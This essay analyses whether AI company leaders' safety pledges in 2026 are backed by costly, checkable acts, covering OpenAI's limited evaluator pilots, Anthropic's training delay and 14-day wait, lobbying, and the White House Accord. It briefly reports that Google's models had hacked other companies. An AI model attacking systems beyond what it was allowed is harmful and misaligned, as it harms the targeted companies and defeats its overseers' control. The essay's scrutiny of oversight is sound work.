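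Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good picks but says their access is nothing like an employee's. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. They also can't read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who aren't on the approved list approach Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, an employee with something embarrassing to report might reasonably keep quiet.

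OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their view of the programme.

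OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. They may, and outsiders will be able to see whether access improves because Apollo insisted on terms that let it tell the public about the limits on its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Altman has so far kept part of his promise. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own, though Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised.

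### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

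Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That is a fair point about competition, but the effect on safety looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this figure is probably a slight underestimate. It is so low partly because Anthropic can keep finding better methods through its other research while it waits to start the big run.

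The model behind that estimate depends on contested assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. But delaying one training run is unlikely to delay the danger by the same amount of time unless the research behind the run stops too.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original November date or see when training starts. Tech Trenches also points out that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic may have given up more by moving staff than by waiting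 six weeks, because those staff would otherwise have been working on better models.

The second commitment concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and his proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same organisation's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers could keep working during the wait with the previous AI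 model, which is only slightly worse.

The short wait therefore does more than the longer training delay, provided Anthropic repeats it. But Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and neither 37 days nor 126 comes close to that. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison is harsh, since Amodei described the offer as a first small step, but Häggström is right that the delay is small compared with a year or two.

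The 14-day wait is also hard to verify. Alignment and security research are exempt, but much of that work resembles capabilities research, so Anthropic has to decide what qualifies. The company could let METR's staff inspect a log of every job that used a new model during the wait and publish whether Anthropic followed the rule. This would take little effort and make the promise much harder to break unnoticed.

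### What the other companies did

Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, but Google has shown little sign of slowing down. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause around the beginning of September, OpenAI was the only other leading lab that had announced one. Google's models had also hacked other companies, but Google either kept training or paused without announcing it.

Musk's company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, which helps a rival train models sooner and fits his prediction that research wouldn't slow.

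Mark Zuckerberg claims that labs can set their own pace. The only action that supports this claim is Meta's delay of its Muse agent, though only Meta knows how much of the delay was for safety.

Microsoft's draft code supports Satya Nadella's emphasis on human control, though the company hasn't yet used the code in training. In July, Microsoft and Nvidia led an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief reports that nearly every major technology company signed it. OpenAI joined late and Anthropic didn't sign. The letter was consistent with Nadella's later condition that open models must thrive, but signing it required almost no sacrifice from the signatories.

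Nvidia's safety platform fits Jensen Huang's belief that safety is an engineering problem. Nvidia spent money and engineers' time building it, but the platform also gives customers another reason to buy the company's servers.

### Donations and draft bills

A political donation does well on two of the three questions, because the donor can't take the money back and outsiders can often trace it. The largest early sums went towards fighting state AI laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on frontier developers. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* describes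 a linked advocacy group, Build American AI, that set out to fight state regulation. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PAC for state elections.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donation matches what Amodei says in public, though it is only about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

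Brockman's position is harder to interpret. On 30 November he and Altman published an essay saying that people must remain in control, and Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. The essay specified no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. Brockman may sincerely want federal rules rather than different rules in every state. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the states had passed laws on frontier AI and Congress hadn't, so defeating state rules would have left companies with fewer limits until Congress acted.

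Companies also lobby over chips. Transformer reported in November 2025 that Amazon was supporting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it. Each position matched the company's commercial interest, since Amazon buys the chips and Nvidia wanted to sell them in both countries.

Anthropic's lobbying hasn't always matched its essays. In June, Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could have halted a model only by going to court over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage,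 or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

That is considerably weaker than the June proposal, which would let the government block a model that failed its tests. Critics said the draft would also have overridden parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have been offering a compromise it thought could pass, but it corrected the draft only after the public learned of it, so its private lobbying deserves as much attention as its essays.

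### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft isn't on the list, although Nadella had asked two weeks earlier for mechanisms to put pacing into practice.

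The signatories agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House set deadlines for the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and for minimum standards for internal controls to be ready by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before the standards they should apply are settled.

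Executives who warn and executives who reassure both joined the Accord. Huang could sign it without contradicting himself, since he supports outside auditors and the commitments aren't law. The Accord also lets a company keep only the easier of two promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying its evaluator programme supports its commitments under the Accord. The narrow pilots may well satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-like access.

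### "If we stop, somebody worse will lead"

Companies that do less than their leaders' words suggest usually argue that stopping alone would let rivals who care less about the risk take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason for changing its policy. But every company can use this excuse by pointing to its rivals at home or to China.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the excuse justifies less than the company claimed in February. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, paused training for several weeks in the summer and then delayed its next big run, yet it was still among the leaders in December. OpenAI also survived its pauses. A leading company can evidently lose weeks, and perhaps a few months, and remain competitive.

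Competition from China may leave American companies more room to slow down than their executives imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese labs learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would also give them less to copy. The article concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

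Competition is a much stronger argument against a pause lasting years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American company could manage alone and which probably requires an agreement with China. Competition is therefore a good reason for Anthropic not to stop indefinitely by itself, but a poor reason for OpenAI to keep evaluators off Slack or for any company to refuse to say when it starts a training run.

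A company that is willing to pause AI development if its rivals do could make a promise that names the rivals, the length of the pause and the outsider who would confirm that everyone had complied. The promise would require little of the company until the rivals accepted it, but abandoning it after that would be embarrassing.

### Which words cost something

The table applies the three questions to the main acts.

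| Leader's position | What the company did | Cost | Can outsiders check? | Could it reverse this quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: some models are too dangerous to release | Held back Mythos | Part of its lead | Mostly | No |
| Amodei: outsiders should see inside | Gave METR broad access | Some secrecy and control | Yes, apart from redactions | No, METR could object |
| Amodei: slow the frontier | Delayed one training run; 14-day wait | Weeks, plus staff time | Barely | Yes |
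| Altman: pace the frontier | Paused training; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Weeks, plus a planned release | The release, yes | The pauses, yes |
| Altman: employee-like access | Started four narrow pilots | Modest | Yes, mostly | No, but they are short |
| Hassabis and Musk: support for pacing | Signed the Accord | Little so far | Partly, once auditors start | Unlikely |
| Zuckerberg: labs can pace themselves | Delayed Muse | Months of sales | The delay, but not the reason | It is already over |
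| Nadella: humans in control | Drafted a code | Little so far | The text, but not its use | No |
| Huang: safety is engineering | Built a safety platform | Engineering work it can recoup | Yes, for the open-source part | No |

The evidence that executives mean what they say about danger is strongest for Amodei and Altman, because their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld products they could have sold. The evidence is weaker for their statements about pacing, which means slowing work on successor models, because the companies have given up much less to do that than to keep particular models from customers. Anthropic also withdrew the one written promise that would have forced it to stop.
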